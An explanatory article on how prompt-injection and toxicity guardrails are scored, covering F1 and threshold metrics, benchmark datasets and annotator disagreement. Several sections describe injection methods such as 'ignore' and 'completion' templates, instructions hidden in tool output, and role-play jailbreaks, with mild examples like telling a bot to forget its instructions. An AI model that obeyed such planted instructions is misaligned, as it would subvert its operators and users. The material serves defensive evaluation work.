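# How prompt-injection and toxicity classifiers are evaluated: datasets, labels and baselines

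## What do these classifiers decide, and what does an F1 score measure?

A guardrail is a classifier, or a system of classifiers, that screens text entering or leaving a large language model and blocks whatever it flags. Some guardrails look for prompt injection, which is text that tries to make the model follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. Others look for toxic language, which is abusive, hateful or otherwise harmful. Developers usually compare guardrails by running them on public sets of labelled examples and reporting F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines the share of bad items a classifier catches with the share of flagged items that are actually bad. The score also depends heavily on the test data and its labels, the proportion of attacks among the examples, and the developer's cut-off for flagging text, although people tend to read it as a property of the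 classifier.

### Where the classifier sits and what it returns

In the simplest arrangement, the classifier is a gate in front of the model. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, describes a gate that receives one string of text, keeps no record of earlier ones, and either blocks the string or forwards it unchanged. If the gate blocks a string by mistake, the error is final because the text never reaches the model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, distinguishes checks before the model runs, checks on its internal state while it runs, and checks on the finished answer, where a stock refusal replaces anything the guardrail flags. Guardrails range from keyword rules to small trained classifiers to a second language model.

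A detector's task also depends on who runs it. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) point out in *PromptShield* that an application developer can screen only one application's queries, while a model provider has to screen everyone's. The provider's task is harder because its traffic includes a vast amount of ordinary chat that the detector must not flag.

Some classifiers return scores, while others return only a yes or no. Perspective API, a free comment-scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, returns a number between 0 and 1 for toxicity and separate numbers for attributes such as insult and threat. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety returned a whole number from 0 to 6 for each category when Meta's researchers tested it in 2023. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails returned only a yes or no, according to *RigorLLM* (2024), which introduced a competing guardrail.

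Llama Guard, a guardrail released by Meta (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023), is a language model that writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its verdict and, if the text is unsafe, adds the codes of the categories it violates. The verdict is a single token (the unit in which a language model produces text) at the start of the output, so its probability can serve as a score. A program has to parse the output, which can fail. When Inan and colleagues gave the same task to Llama 2, the model underneath Llama Guard, without further training, it produced only malformed answers, and they recorded its result as zero.

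### Injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and toxic comments

The things a guardrail may have to catch overlap, and researchers do not all define them the same way. A common set of definitions, with mild examples, follows.

| Term | Meaning | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user types the unauthorised instruction | A customer tells a shop's help bot to forget its instructions and write a poem about pirates |
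| Indirect prompt injection | The instruction sits in a document, email or tool output that the model processes | A text sent for summary ends with a line telling the model to output the word "Injected" instead |
| Jailbreak | A prompt written to get a model to break its own safety rules | A user asks the model to play a character without rules and, in that role, to insult a colleague |
| Harmful request | A plain request for something the model should not supply | A user asks outright for an insulting message to send to a colleague |
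| Toxicity | Abusive or hateful language, under the labelling rules of some dataset | "You are an idiot, nobody wants you here" |

The summary example is from Jacob and colleagues, who used the Declaration of Independence as the text. They distinguish injections from jailbreaks by their target. A jailbreak works against the model's safety training, while an injection works against the application's instructions and may have perfectly innocent content, such as a poem about pirates. An earlier taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection. The software developer Willison calls this a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a blog post on that taxonomy.

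The dispute affects scoring. Jacob and colleagues treat messages typed straight into a plain chatbot as benign, reasoning that users are unlikely to attack themselves and that there is no application to subvert. Shire and Kim include explicit overrides and role-play prompts among their attack types. If a classifier flags a message telling a plain chatbot to disregard its earlier instructions, that counts as a false positive on Jacob and colleagues' benchmark but could be a correct detection on Shire and Kim's.

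A jailbreak can have the same aim as a plain harmful request and differ only in how it is presented. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) calls the first an adversarial prompt and the second a vanilla prompt, and reports that the open guardrails of mid-2024 handled vanilla prompts tolerably but struggled with adversarial ones. The paper's own model, also called WildGuard, classifies whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Refusal needs a separate label because a useful answer and a needless refusal can both be harmless, as when someone asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and a harm score would not distinguish them.

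Toxicity has the loosest definition. On Perspective API's *How it Works* page, Jigsaw defines it as a comment that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object that whether such comments make people leave is an empirical question, and that the evidence for it is shaky. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time those people spent there. They also object to researchers using the toxicity score to measure hate speech or incivility, which are different from toxicity.

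An operator might want a single model for several of these tasks because all of this content can arrive through the same input box, each message needs one decision, and every extra model adds delay and cost. But a model that does well at one task may do poorly at another. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, labelled 10,166 real prompts to the chatbot Vicuna for toxicity and gave jailbreaks an additional label. They trained a small language model on a combination of six older toxicity datasets, and it caught 37.2% of the toxic prompts and 5.1% of the jailbreaks. The same model caught 68.7% and 83.5% after training on ToxicChat's own examples. The jailbreak percentages are rough because jailbreaks made up only 1.75% of the data, or about ninety prompts in the test half, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

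### From a thousand items to one number

Whatever form the output takes, an evaluator who wants an F1 score must turn it into a yes or a no for each item and compare the verdicts with the labels. That gives four counts, the confusion matrix. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 prompts, of which 300 are injections (the positive class) and 700 are benign, and a detector produces these results:

| | Flagged | Passed |
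|---|---|---|
| Injection (300) | 250 true positives (TP) | 50 false negatives (FN) |
| Benign (700) | 100 false positives (FP) | 600 true negatives (TN) |

Recall is the share of injections that the detector flags, TP / (TP + FN) = 250/300 = 0.833. Precision is the share of flagged items that are injections, TP / (TP + FP) = 250/350 = 0.714. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that the detector flags, FP / (FP + TN) = 100/700 = 0.143. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, (TP + TN) / 1,000 = 0.850.

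F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), that is, the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. Since 1/P = (TP + FP)/TP and 1/R = (TP + FN)/TP, the average of the two is (2TP + FP + FN)/2TP, and turning that upside down gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{500}{650} = 0.769.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two. A detector with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average of the two is 0.55. A high F1 therefore requires both high precision and high recall.

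Very different detectors can nevertheless land on the same value. The counts above belong to one of three matrices that Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, constructed to show this. Read as the results of three injection detectors, they look like this:

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections caught, of 300 | 250 | 195 | 280 |
| Benign prompts blocked, of 700 | 100 | 12 | 148 |
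| Recall | 0.833 | 0.650 | 0.933 |
| Precision | 0.714 | 0.942 | 0.654 |
| FPR | 0.143 | 0.017 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy | 0.850 | 0.883 | 0.832 |
| F1 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 |

Detector B misses more than a third of the attacks but blocks very few harmless prompts. Detector C misses only 20 attacks but blocks one harmless prompt in five. No operator would be indifferent between them, and Christen and colleagues conclude that F1 should always be reported with precision and recall. They add that the weights of precision and recall in F1 are not fixed. When F1 is rewritten as an ordinary weighted average of the two, recall has a weight of 0.592 for detector B and 0.412 for detector C. In both cases, the lower of the two measures has the larger weight.

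True negatives do not appear in the formula at all. Add 9,000 easy benign prompts to the test set, all of which detector A passes correctly, and its FPR drops from 14.3% to about 1%, its accuracy rises to 98.5%, and its F1 stays at 0.769. (If the new prompts set off false alarms at the old rate, precision and F1 would fall, which is how F1 comes to depend on the share of attacks in the test set.)

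F1 also depends on which class is treated as positive, even when the detectors' verdicts stay the same. If "benign" is the positive class, detector A still has 150 errors, but the 600 prompts it correctly passed replace the 250 it correctly flagged in the calculation, and its F1 becomes 1,200/1,350 = 0.889. Detectors B and C move to 0.922 and 0.868, so the three are no longer tied.

Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) organised OffensEval, a contest in detecting offensive tweets, and reported it in *SemEval-2019 Task 6*. The test set had 620 inoffensive tweets and 240 offensive ones. A program that labels every tweet inoffensive has an F1 of 0.84 if "inoffensive" is the positive class and 0 if "offensive" is. The organisers used macro-averaged F1, the plain average of the two, which gives this program 0.42. A program that labels every tweet offensive gets 0.22 by the same measure. An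 unexplained "F1" in a results table is therefore ambiguous, because it could refer to the attack class alone or to an average over both classes.

Precision estimates the probability that an alarm is correct, and recall estimates the probability that an attack is caught. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is not the probability of anything, so a value such as 0.769 is hard to interpret. Hand, Christen and a co-author proposed a variant that is easier to interpret, F\* = TP / (TP + FP + FN), which is the share of correct alarms among all items that are attacks or raised an alarm. For detector A, F\* is 250/400 = 0.625. F\* always ranks classifiers on a given test set in the same order as F1, so it does not address the other objections to F1.

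### Thresholds and areas under curves

A classifier that returns a score has a separate confusion matrix for each threshold, the score above which it flags an item. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, but it can raise or lower precision. An F1 score describes the classifier at a single threshold, which either the evaluator chose or the developer set. For Perspective API, Lin and colleagues used 0.7, as its website recommended, and the *RigorLLM* experiments used 0.5.

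Two other common metrics cover all thresholds, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose one. The first is ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against FPR at every threshold. ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUC's weakness is that it includes performance at false-positive rates at which nobody would run a filter. On the PromptShield benchmark, Jacob and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.874 for Meta's detector PromptGuard and 0.765 for a rival, InjecGuard. But when both were set to flag 1% of benign items, a rate an operator might use, PromptGuard caught 12.8% of the attacks and InjecGuard caught 20.4%.

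The other metric is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which plots precision against recall over the same sweep of thresholds. Like F1, it ignores true negatives and depends on how common the positive class is, since a scorer that guesses at random gets an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of positives. Both areas require a graded score, because a guardrail that outputs only yes or no gives a single point instead of a curve.

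### How F1 became the headline figure

F1 was made for search engines. Christen and colleagues trace it to van Rijsbergen's 1979 book *Information Retrieval*. It ignores true negatives, which made sense for search because nobody cares about the countless irrelevant documents that a search correctly leaves out. Chinchor brought the measure to a 1992 contest in extracting facts from text and named it the F-measure, apparently through a mix-up with another function called F in van Rijsbergen's book. It then spread through language processing, usually without anyone arguing for it. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, called it unsuitable in most contexts. His complaint applies to a filter in front of a chatbot, where true negatives matter because each one is a harmless request that got an answer.

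F1 was not the main metric in early work on abusive comments. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) judged their classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia by ROC AUC and by rank correlation with human ratings, and found it as good as three crowd workers combined. That collaboration between Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation grew into Perspective API, which became the field's standard tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, 83 of which used it mainly as a system to test. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stops after December 31, 2026.

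Public contests encouraged the use of F1 because toxic text is usually the minority, so a program can ignore it and still have high accuracy. In OffensEval, a program that never flags anything is right 72% of the time. In the contest's second task, separating targeted insults from general swearing, always giving the more common answer is right 89% of the time. Pedersen's three systems for that task, reported in *Duluth at SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2020), were less accurate than that (77% to 88%) but had higher macro F1 (0.52 to 0.60, against 0.47). Zampieri and colleagues gave class imbalance as their reason for making macro F1 the official measure.

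In December 2023, Inan and colleagues used AUPRC rather than F1 as the main metric for Llama Guard, an early guardrail for language models. This followed *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which described OpenAI's moderation system. Inan and colleagues put F1 in an appendix, to compare Llama Guard with Azure's service and GPT-4, neither of which supplied the probabilities that AUPRC requires. In March 2024, *RigorLLM* reported both AUPRC and F1, but only F1 for NeMo Guardrails. By June 2024, Rao and colleagues were using F1 to compare WildGuard with open models, GPT-4 and a list of refusal keywords.

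That sequence suggests that F1 caught on because it was the only familiar summary metric that could be calculated for every system once some of them returned only a label. But comparing F1 scores hid the threshold, since each system came with its own.

Most evaluations of prompt-injection detectors also report one aggregate figure, typically F1, on test data from the same distribution as the training data, according to Shire and Kim (2026). Jacob and colleagues (2025) instead reported recall at fixed, very low false-positive rates. Papers on content-safety guardrails still lead with F1 too. *CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a guardrail for Chinese text, and its abstract reports a 15.92% improvement in F1 over a competitor, Qwen3Guard-8B-Strict, on the paper's own benchmark. That improvement is relative. CHILLGuard scored 89.77 out of 100, so the competitor scored about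 77, a gap of about 12 points.

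## What is in the benchmark datasets, and what do they count as positive?

The public datasets behind most reported F1 scores define attacks and toxicity differently. Some of their text comes from real users, some from people playing games against a model, and much of it from language models filling in templates.

### Datasets for prompt injection

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 public datasets into one benchmark and lists each one's size and share of attacks. Most of the figures below come from that list. "Sample" means that Fomin used part of a larger dataset, usually about 10,000 items.

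| Dataset | Where the text comes from | Size and share of attacks | What counts as an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | Questions, searches and injections that a software company assembled | 662; 40% | Tricking a model into writing something its provider did not intend |
| safe-guard | A 2024 release by Erdogan and colleagues | 8,236 in the training split; 30% | Mainly manipulation of the model's context |
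| Qualifire | Mostly English chatbot prompts | 5,000; 40% | Injections and role-play jailbreaks |
| SPML | GPT-4 | 1,871 system prompts with up to 25 user messages each | A message that tries to change what the system prompt lays down |
| BIPIA | Emails, code and tables with an inserted instruction | Sample of 15,000; 95% | The inserted instruction |
| InjecAgent | Simulated tool output | 1,054; 100% | An attacker's instruction in the tool output |
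| LLMail-Inject | Emails from entrants to a Microsoft challenge | Sample of 9,998; 100% | An instruction in the email |
| Mosscap and Gandalf | Players of password games run by the security company Lakera | Sample of 10,114; 100% | Any attempt to extract the password |
| PromptShield | Public chat and instruction data, with attacks added from templates | About 24,000 for evaluation | An instruction that subverts an application's prompt |

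The deepset collection has 263 injections and 399 legitimate prompts, which are questions and keyword searches, according to deepset's *How to Prevent Prompt Injections*. The company added translations. It also added prompts that combine a legitimate request with an injection, because such prompts had fooled its first classifiers. Injections make up 37% of the 546 training prompts and 52% of the 116 test prompts.

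The legitimate prompts matter as much as the injections, because a classifier trained on the set learns the differences between the two. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) ran deepset's classifier on a new test set. It correctly classified as legitimate 66 of 68 plain questions and 19 of 20 harmless prompts that contained attack vocabulary. But it flagged all 322 harmless prompts that combined a task with a document, such as a request to summarise a text, probably because deepset's legitimate examples are questions and searches and include no prompts of this kind. Deepset advises users whose legitimate prompts look very different to replace these examples with their own and retrain.

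In other datasets, the label depends on text outside the message. *SPML* (2024) includes a dataset for testing attacks on system prompts, which are an operator's standing instructions to a model. GPT-4 wrote the system prompts and most of the user messages. The message "Your name is Rick Sanchez" is an attack if the system prompt names the chatbot Code Copilot, but would be harmless without that instruction. A detector that reads only the user's message therefore lacks information it needs to label the message correctly.

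The messages in that dataset range from blunt contradictions like this one to the same contradictions expressed using known jailbreak techniques. As a detector, GPT-4 missed 27.6% of the blunt messages but only 4.3% of the jailbreak-style ones. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, missing 11.7% of the blunt messages and 28.3% of the jailbreak-style ones. Which type is harder therefore depends on the detector, and a dataset's mix of the two can determine which detector scores better.

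BIPIA and InjecAgent cover indirect injection. In InjecAgent, a user makes a harmless request, such as checking an order, and the assistant calls a tool whose output contains an attacker's instruction. Fomin rebuilt each case as a complete conversation, including the tool descriptions. An evaluator who gives the detector only the tool output is running a different test, even though both are called InjecAgent.

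Jacob and colleagues built the attacks in PromptShield's evaluation data by adding instructions to ordinary application inputs. They used four methods:

- The simplest appends the attacker's instruction with nothing else.
- The "ignore" attack first tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions.
- The "completion" attack first supplies a plausible answer to the original task, so that the model treats that task as finished.
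- The combined attack does both.

Each ignore or completion attack has a linking phrase, and the evaluation data use 11 phrases that do not appear among the 10 in the training data. That prevents a detector from succeeding by memorising the phrases, although the underlying methods are the same in both. (The name can mislead. Rahman, Mondol and colleagues (2025) published an unrelated dataset, also called *PromptShield*, of 3,000 prompts that three annotators each labelled.)

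Nobody labelled the individual messages in the password-game datasets. Players of these games try to make a model reveal a secret word, and Fomin counted everything they typed as malicious. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) describes Mosscap as an unlabelled mixture of malicious and benign text and advises against using it as a benchmark. If that description is correct, Fomin counted some benign messages as malicious.

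HiddenLayer sells security products and develops its own injection detector, so its review is a vendor's opinion. The size and attack share it reports for Qualifire match Fomin's. It reports that 37% of deepset is malicious, which is true of the training split but not of the whole set. HiddenLayer also says that deepset's injections mostly try to provoke politically biased speech, and Fomin lists political bias first among that set's attack types.

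HiddenLayer gives weaker evidence for its recommendation against HackAPrompt, a collection from a hacking competition in which many entries try to make a model output "I have been PWNED". It reports that three language models refused these attacks less often than they refused attacks from the datasets it recommends, and takes this as evidence that the HackAPrompt attacks are feeble. But a model also fails to refuse when an attack works, as the company concedes, so a low refusal rate doesn't show whether the attacks are weak or strong. HiddenLayer's objection that the competition had a very narrow goal doesn't depend on the refusal rates and is still valid.

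### Jailbreaks and harmful requests under the name of injection

Jacob and colleagues define an attack most narrowly. They count even toxic messages and policy violations as benign unless those messages subvert an application's prompt. They also removed toxic messages from one of their two large sources of chat data, so the benchmark seldom tests how a detector classifies them.

Other collections count a much wider range of prompts as injections. deepset's definition includes tricking a model into hate speech, which this field more often calls a jailbreak. Qualifire's positives include role-play jailbreaks. *GenTel-Safe* (2024) presents a benchmark for injection attacks with more than 170,000 items, half of them benign. Its attacks combine material from existing safety and jailbreak datasets with attack templates that GPT-4o rewrote. Lakera's *Evaluation Datasets*, a list for customers testing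 its product, puts 21,318 prompts from Salad-Data under "Prompt Injection". Lakera describes them as jailbreak attempts on subjects such as illegal drugs and fraud.

Training data contains the same mixture. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a detector of the same name, whose developers took malicious training examples from 12 public datasets and generated others themselves. Three of the 12 datasets have "jailbreak" in their titles. A detector trained this way may flag jailbreaks by design, but those flags would count as false positives on PromptShield's chat data.

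A detector that makes no mistakes by its own definition of a positive can still have a much lower F1 on a test set that uses a different definition. Suppose that 40% of the positives in a test set are jailbreaks, and that a detector built only for injections flags every injection, no jailbreaks and nothing benign. An evaluator who saw only its F1 would conclude that the detector was mediocre, because a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6 give an F1 of 2 × 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.75.

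A user might ask a plain chatbot to play a character without rules and insult a colleague. This request is benign in PromptShield but fits Qualifire's positive class. It is also positive in ToxicChat, because Lin and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a special case of toxic input. No detector can agree with all three datasets on such requests, and a PromptShield score is a poor basis for choosing a detector to block them.

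### Datasets for toxicity and harmful content

The older toxicity datasets contain comments that people wrote to each other. Civil Comments, for instance, consists of reader comments from news sites. Each comment's toxicity score is the share of crowd workers who called it toxic, so an evaluator has to choose a cut-off, commonly one half, to decide which comments count as positive.

Lin and colleagues built ToxicChat from messages that users sent to a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna between March 30 and April 12, 2023. Four researchers labeled the messages using the definitions from OffensEval, a contest on offensive tweets. In a trial on 720 messages, they agreed 96% of the time. After that, two of them labeled each message, and the group discussed every conflict until it reached agreement.

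People did not read all of the data, however. To save work, Lin and colleagues ran the first 7,599 messages through Perspective API and labelled the 4,668 that scored below about 0.04 as non-toxic. In the trial, this rule would have missed one toxic message in 48. They calculated their results only on messages that people had labelled, so toxic messages make up a larger share of the test data than of the whole dataset, where the share is 7.1%.

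Guardrail datasets differ in whether annotators judge the prompt, the model's response or both. ToxicChat, Aegis and OpenAI's moderation dataset have labels for prompts, BeaverTails has labels for responses, and WildGuardTest and Aegis 2.0 have labels for both. A dangerous question followed by a polite refusal is therefore positive in a prompt test and negative in a response test.

The rules also differ on profanity. OffensEval counted untargeted swearing as offensive, so a tweet swearing about a broken printer is positive. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one rude enough to make someone leave the conversation, so the same tweet would probably be negative.

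Jigsaw's rule and most guardrail policies also differ on fiction and on the mere mention of a subject, because Jigsaw's rule is about tone and most guardrail policies are about topic. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the policy behind guardrail models from Alibaba's Qwen team. Its violence category includes depictions of violence as well as instructions for committing it, so a battle scene in a novel could qualify. Its sexual category includes any sexual references. Read literally, that includes a question about contraception. Other categories cover copyright violations, private information and false claims about governments. A courteous message can break all of these rules without counting as toxic under Jigsaw's.

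### One guardrail under two policies

Qwen3Guard can be used to measure how much such differences matter. Most guardrails return "safe" or "unsafe", but this one has a third verdict, "controversial", for text whose status depends on the context or on the operator's policy. Controversial text counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. The modes differ only in this, so the gap between their scores comes from the controversial items.

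These are the F1 scores (out of 100) that the Qwen team reports for its 8-billion-parameter model:

| Benchmark | Text judged | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Prompt | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Prompt | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | Prompt | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Prompt | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardTest | Prompt | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Response | 86.1 | 86.4 |
| WildGuardTest | Response | 78.9 | 77.3 |
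| BeaverTails | Response | 86.6 | 85.5 |

Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, give the same prompt figures to the decimal point in a comparison with their own guardrail. They probably copied the figures from the Qwen report, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

Switching from strict to loose raises F1 by 13.9 points on ToxicChat and lowers it by 15.4 on Aegis. A little algebra shows what that implies about the labels. Suppose that loose mode flags *m* items, of which TP are true positives, and that the dataset has *p* positives in total. Strict mode flags the same items plus *n* controversial ones, and a share *q* of those are positive under the dataset's labels. Then

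$$F_1^{\text{loose}} = \frac{2\,TP}{m+p}, \qquad F_1^{\text{strict}} = \frac{2\,TP + 2qn}{m+p+n}.$$

The strict score is a weighted average of the loose score and 2*q*, so it lies between them. On ToxicChat the strict score is 0.689, below the loose score, so 2*q* is less than 0.689. This means the annotators marked less than 34.5% of the controversial prompts (*q*) as toxic. On Aegis the strict score is 0.914, above the loose score, so 2*q* is more than 0.914, and the annotators marked more than 45.7% of the controversial prompts as unsafe.

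The Qwen team attributes this to labeling policy, describing ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation as much more permissive than Aegis. Policy probably explains most of the difference, but the datasets also contain different prompts. Toxic messages are rare in ToxicChat, so more of its borderline items may be harmless by any standard. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to label the same prompts under both policies.

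To create the third category, "controversial", the Qwen team trained some models to lean towards "safe" and others towards "unsafe" by varying the mix of training examples. The models then labelled data they had not been trained on, and the team marked items "controversial" where the models disagreed. These are not necessarily the items on which people would disagree.

A guardrail with only two verdicts has to compromise between the datasets' policies. When the Qwen team trained a version of its 4-billion-parameter model without the third verdict, it scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis. The comparable three-verdict version scored 80.9 and 90.9, but only by using loose mode for ToxicChat and strict mode for Aegis.

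Differences in labeling policy can also reverse a ranking. WildGuard scores higher than ShieldGemma-9B, a guardrail from Google, on Aegis (89.4 to 70.3) but lower on OpenAI Moderation (72.1 to 82.1). The choice of mode also affects rankings. The Qwen team's report discloses that its headline average of 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks uses the better mode for each benchmark. With a single mode throughout, the average is 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose, both slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, which has only one mode. Operators should expect the lower averages because they have to choose a mode before seeing any labels.

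Response classification is much less sensitive to the setting. The Qwen team suggests that dataset makers disagree about when to intervene. Some label a borderline prompt safe because they assume the model will answer it safely, while others label it unsafe. They disagree less when there is a response to judge. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the small gaps in the last three rows of the table.

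### Text from templates, language models and games

Real attacks are scarce, so dataset makers create synthetic ones. They usually write a few sentence templates, or have a language model write them, and fill in the blanks. A dataset made this way can have much less variety than its size suggests. For example, Akhi's dataset of 5,441 synthetic prompts includes 300 attacks hidden by encodings such as reversed text. These combine only six opening phrases with five encodings. Another 180 attacks, which split an instruction across two variables, use only four connecting phrases and five pairs of variable names.

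Shire and Kim measured how template-derived test items affect detector scores. Two of the six attack types in their benchmark, encoded attacks and injections in tool calls, had few examples in public datasets, so they had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each real example three times. The resulting template-derived items make up 934 of the 3,918 items in the main test split. All three detectors they trained had higher F1 on these items than on the rest. Their fine-tuned DeBERTa model, a small neural text classifier, scored 0.997 on the template-derived items and 0.983 on the rest. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs scored 0.996 and 0.947.

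Repetitive wording explains only part of the gap in F1. Attacks make up 86% of the template-derived items but 43% of the others, and F1 tends to rise with the share of attacks. The published totals allow a rough correction for this. On the whole test split, the word-counting classifier has a false-positive rate of 5.1%, and its F1 implies a recall of about 97.6%. If it had those rates on both kinds of text, its F1 would still be 0.984 on the template-derived items and 0.955 on the others. The share of attacks therefore accounts for about three of the five points between its actual scores. The same calculation explains about half of DeBERTa's smaller gap. Templates probably make the test easier, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

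Shire and Kim call the remaining items "real-source", meaning that they came from public datasets. The largest source of those attacks is SPML, which GPT-4 wrote, and GPT-4o-mini paraphrased every benign prompt taken from a public corpus. The comparison is therefore not between artificial text and human writing. A test on attacks written by people could show a larger or smaller gap.

A result from Akhi suggests that it could be much larger. The second version of an injection detector from the security company ProtectAI scored an F1 of 95.0 out of 100 on Akhi's synthetic test set. On deepset's test split, which Akhi describes as human-written, it caught 22 of the 60 injections (37%) and raised no false alarms, for an F1 of 53.7. Akhi's own classifier, trained on the synthetic data, caught 22% of those injections. But the deepset injections differ from the synthetic ones in content as well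 as authorship. If many of them ask for political opinions, a detector that looks for attempts to override instructions would miss them regardless of who wrote them.

In text collected from games, by contrast, people wrote the attacks, often with great ingenuity, because a game rewards whatever gets past the defence. But every player has the same goal. *SPML* criticises Gandalf and Tensor Trust, another game about protecting a secret, for this and argues that they leave out most of what chatbots do. A detector can do well on such data by learning that requests for a password are suspicious, but that won't help it catch an email that tells an assistant to forward someone's search history.

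Some datasets, such as Fomin's version of the game data, contain only attacks. With no benign items there can be no false positives, so precision is always 1 and F1 depends only on recall, R, as 2R / (1 + R). A detector that catches half of the attacks gets an F1 of 0.67, and one that flags everything gets 1. To measure false positives, an evaluator has to add benign text from another source, and a classifier trained on the combined data may learn to recognise the source instead of the attack.

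## How reliable are the labels, and how much do wrong ones move F1?

A detector can lose points because it uses a different definition of an attack from the test set, because the test set contains labelling mistakes, or because annotators disagreed and the published label records only the view that prevailed. F1 counts all three as classifier errors.

Label errors and disagreements between readers need different remedies. A label error is a label that is wrong under the dataset's own rules, such as "toxic" on a question about how to stop a computer program. Anyone who rereads the item against those rules should agree to change it. But two careful readers of the same rules can disagree over whether a sarcastic remark about a politician is abusive, and rereading won't settle it.

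### How often annotators disagree

HateXplain contains about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three crowd workers labelled each post "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that the workers disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts and on 950 of the 1,892 test posts. For 405 of those 950 (42.6%), all three workers considered the post harmful but split between "hate speech" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues regard this boundary as the main difficulty.

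A guardrail that only blocks or passes text may not need that distinction. The other 545 disputed posts, 29% of the test set, matter more because each was called normal by one annotator and hateful or offensive by another. Merging the two harmful classes therefore removes less than half of the disputes.

Some disputes could be due to carelessness. To check, Muhumuza and colleagues took the hate/offensive disputes and compared the words that annotators had highlighted as the reason for their labels. They measured overlap as the number of words both annotators highlighted divided by the number at least one of them highlighted. The overlap was at least 0.3 in 73.1% of the pairs who had chosen different labels, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that they understood the post in the same way but disagreed about where offensive language becomes hate speech. The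 evidence is weaker for short posts, where a single slur may be the only thing worth highlighting. The researchers also acknowledge that, with three annotators per post, a 2–1 vote could still mean that one person misread it.

Raw agreement can make annotators look more consistent than they are. Suppose two annotators each call 95% of comments benign, but pick the comments at random. They will still agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

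$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If those two annotators agreed on 95% of comments, their kappa would be (0.95 − 0.905)/0.095 = 0.47. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha make similar corrections for larger groups. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an alpha of 0.42 for HateXplain's labels. A Portuguese dataset in which two experts labelled each text as either offensive or not has an alpha of 0.75.

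However, expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) had three annotators per language judge Reddit comments in six languages, with access to the rest of the conversation. Fleiss's kappa for whether a comment was toxic ranged from 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish, with an average of 0.42. When the two labels are about equally common, 0.42 means that a pair of annotators agrees on roughly 71% of comments. Experts annotated the English and Dutch comments and students did the rest, yet agreement in English (0.35) and Dutch was among the lowest. Annotators were asked whether a comment might be perceived as toxic, polarising or negative towards someone, and such a broad question probably lowered agreement.

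Schouten and colleagues then had the annotators review their answers for 47 English comments and sort the disagreements by cause. The answers covered what each comment implied, such as who its target was and whether it described behaviour or character. The annotators classified some differences as slips and others as compatible answers, as when one annotator named a president as the target and another named the president's government. For each main question, identical answers, corrected slips and compatible answers together covered at least 72% of the comments. Most of the remaining differences came from defensible readings of the same text.

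The method is good, but the sample included only comments on which the annotators had already agreed about toxicity. We can therefore learn little from it about why they disagreed over whether other comments were toxic. Those disagreements matter most for F1, because toxicity is the label a guardrail has to match.

### What a majority vote discards

Most datasets turn several opinions into one label by majority vote, which hides whether the vote was split or unanimous. In HateXplain's training set, each post has three annotators, and they disagreed on 48.7% of posts. A classifier that matched every majority label would be 100% accurate but would still contradict at least 16% of the individual judgements (48.7% ÷ 3), because each disputed post has at least one dissenter.

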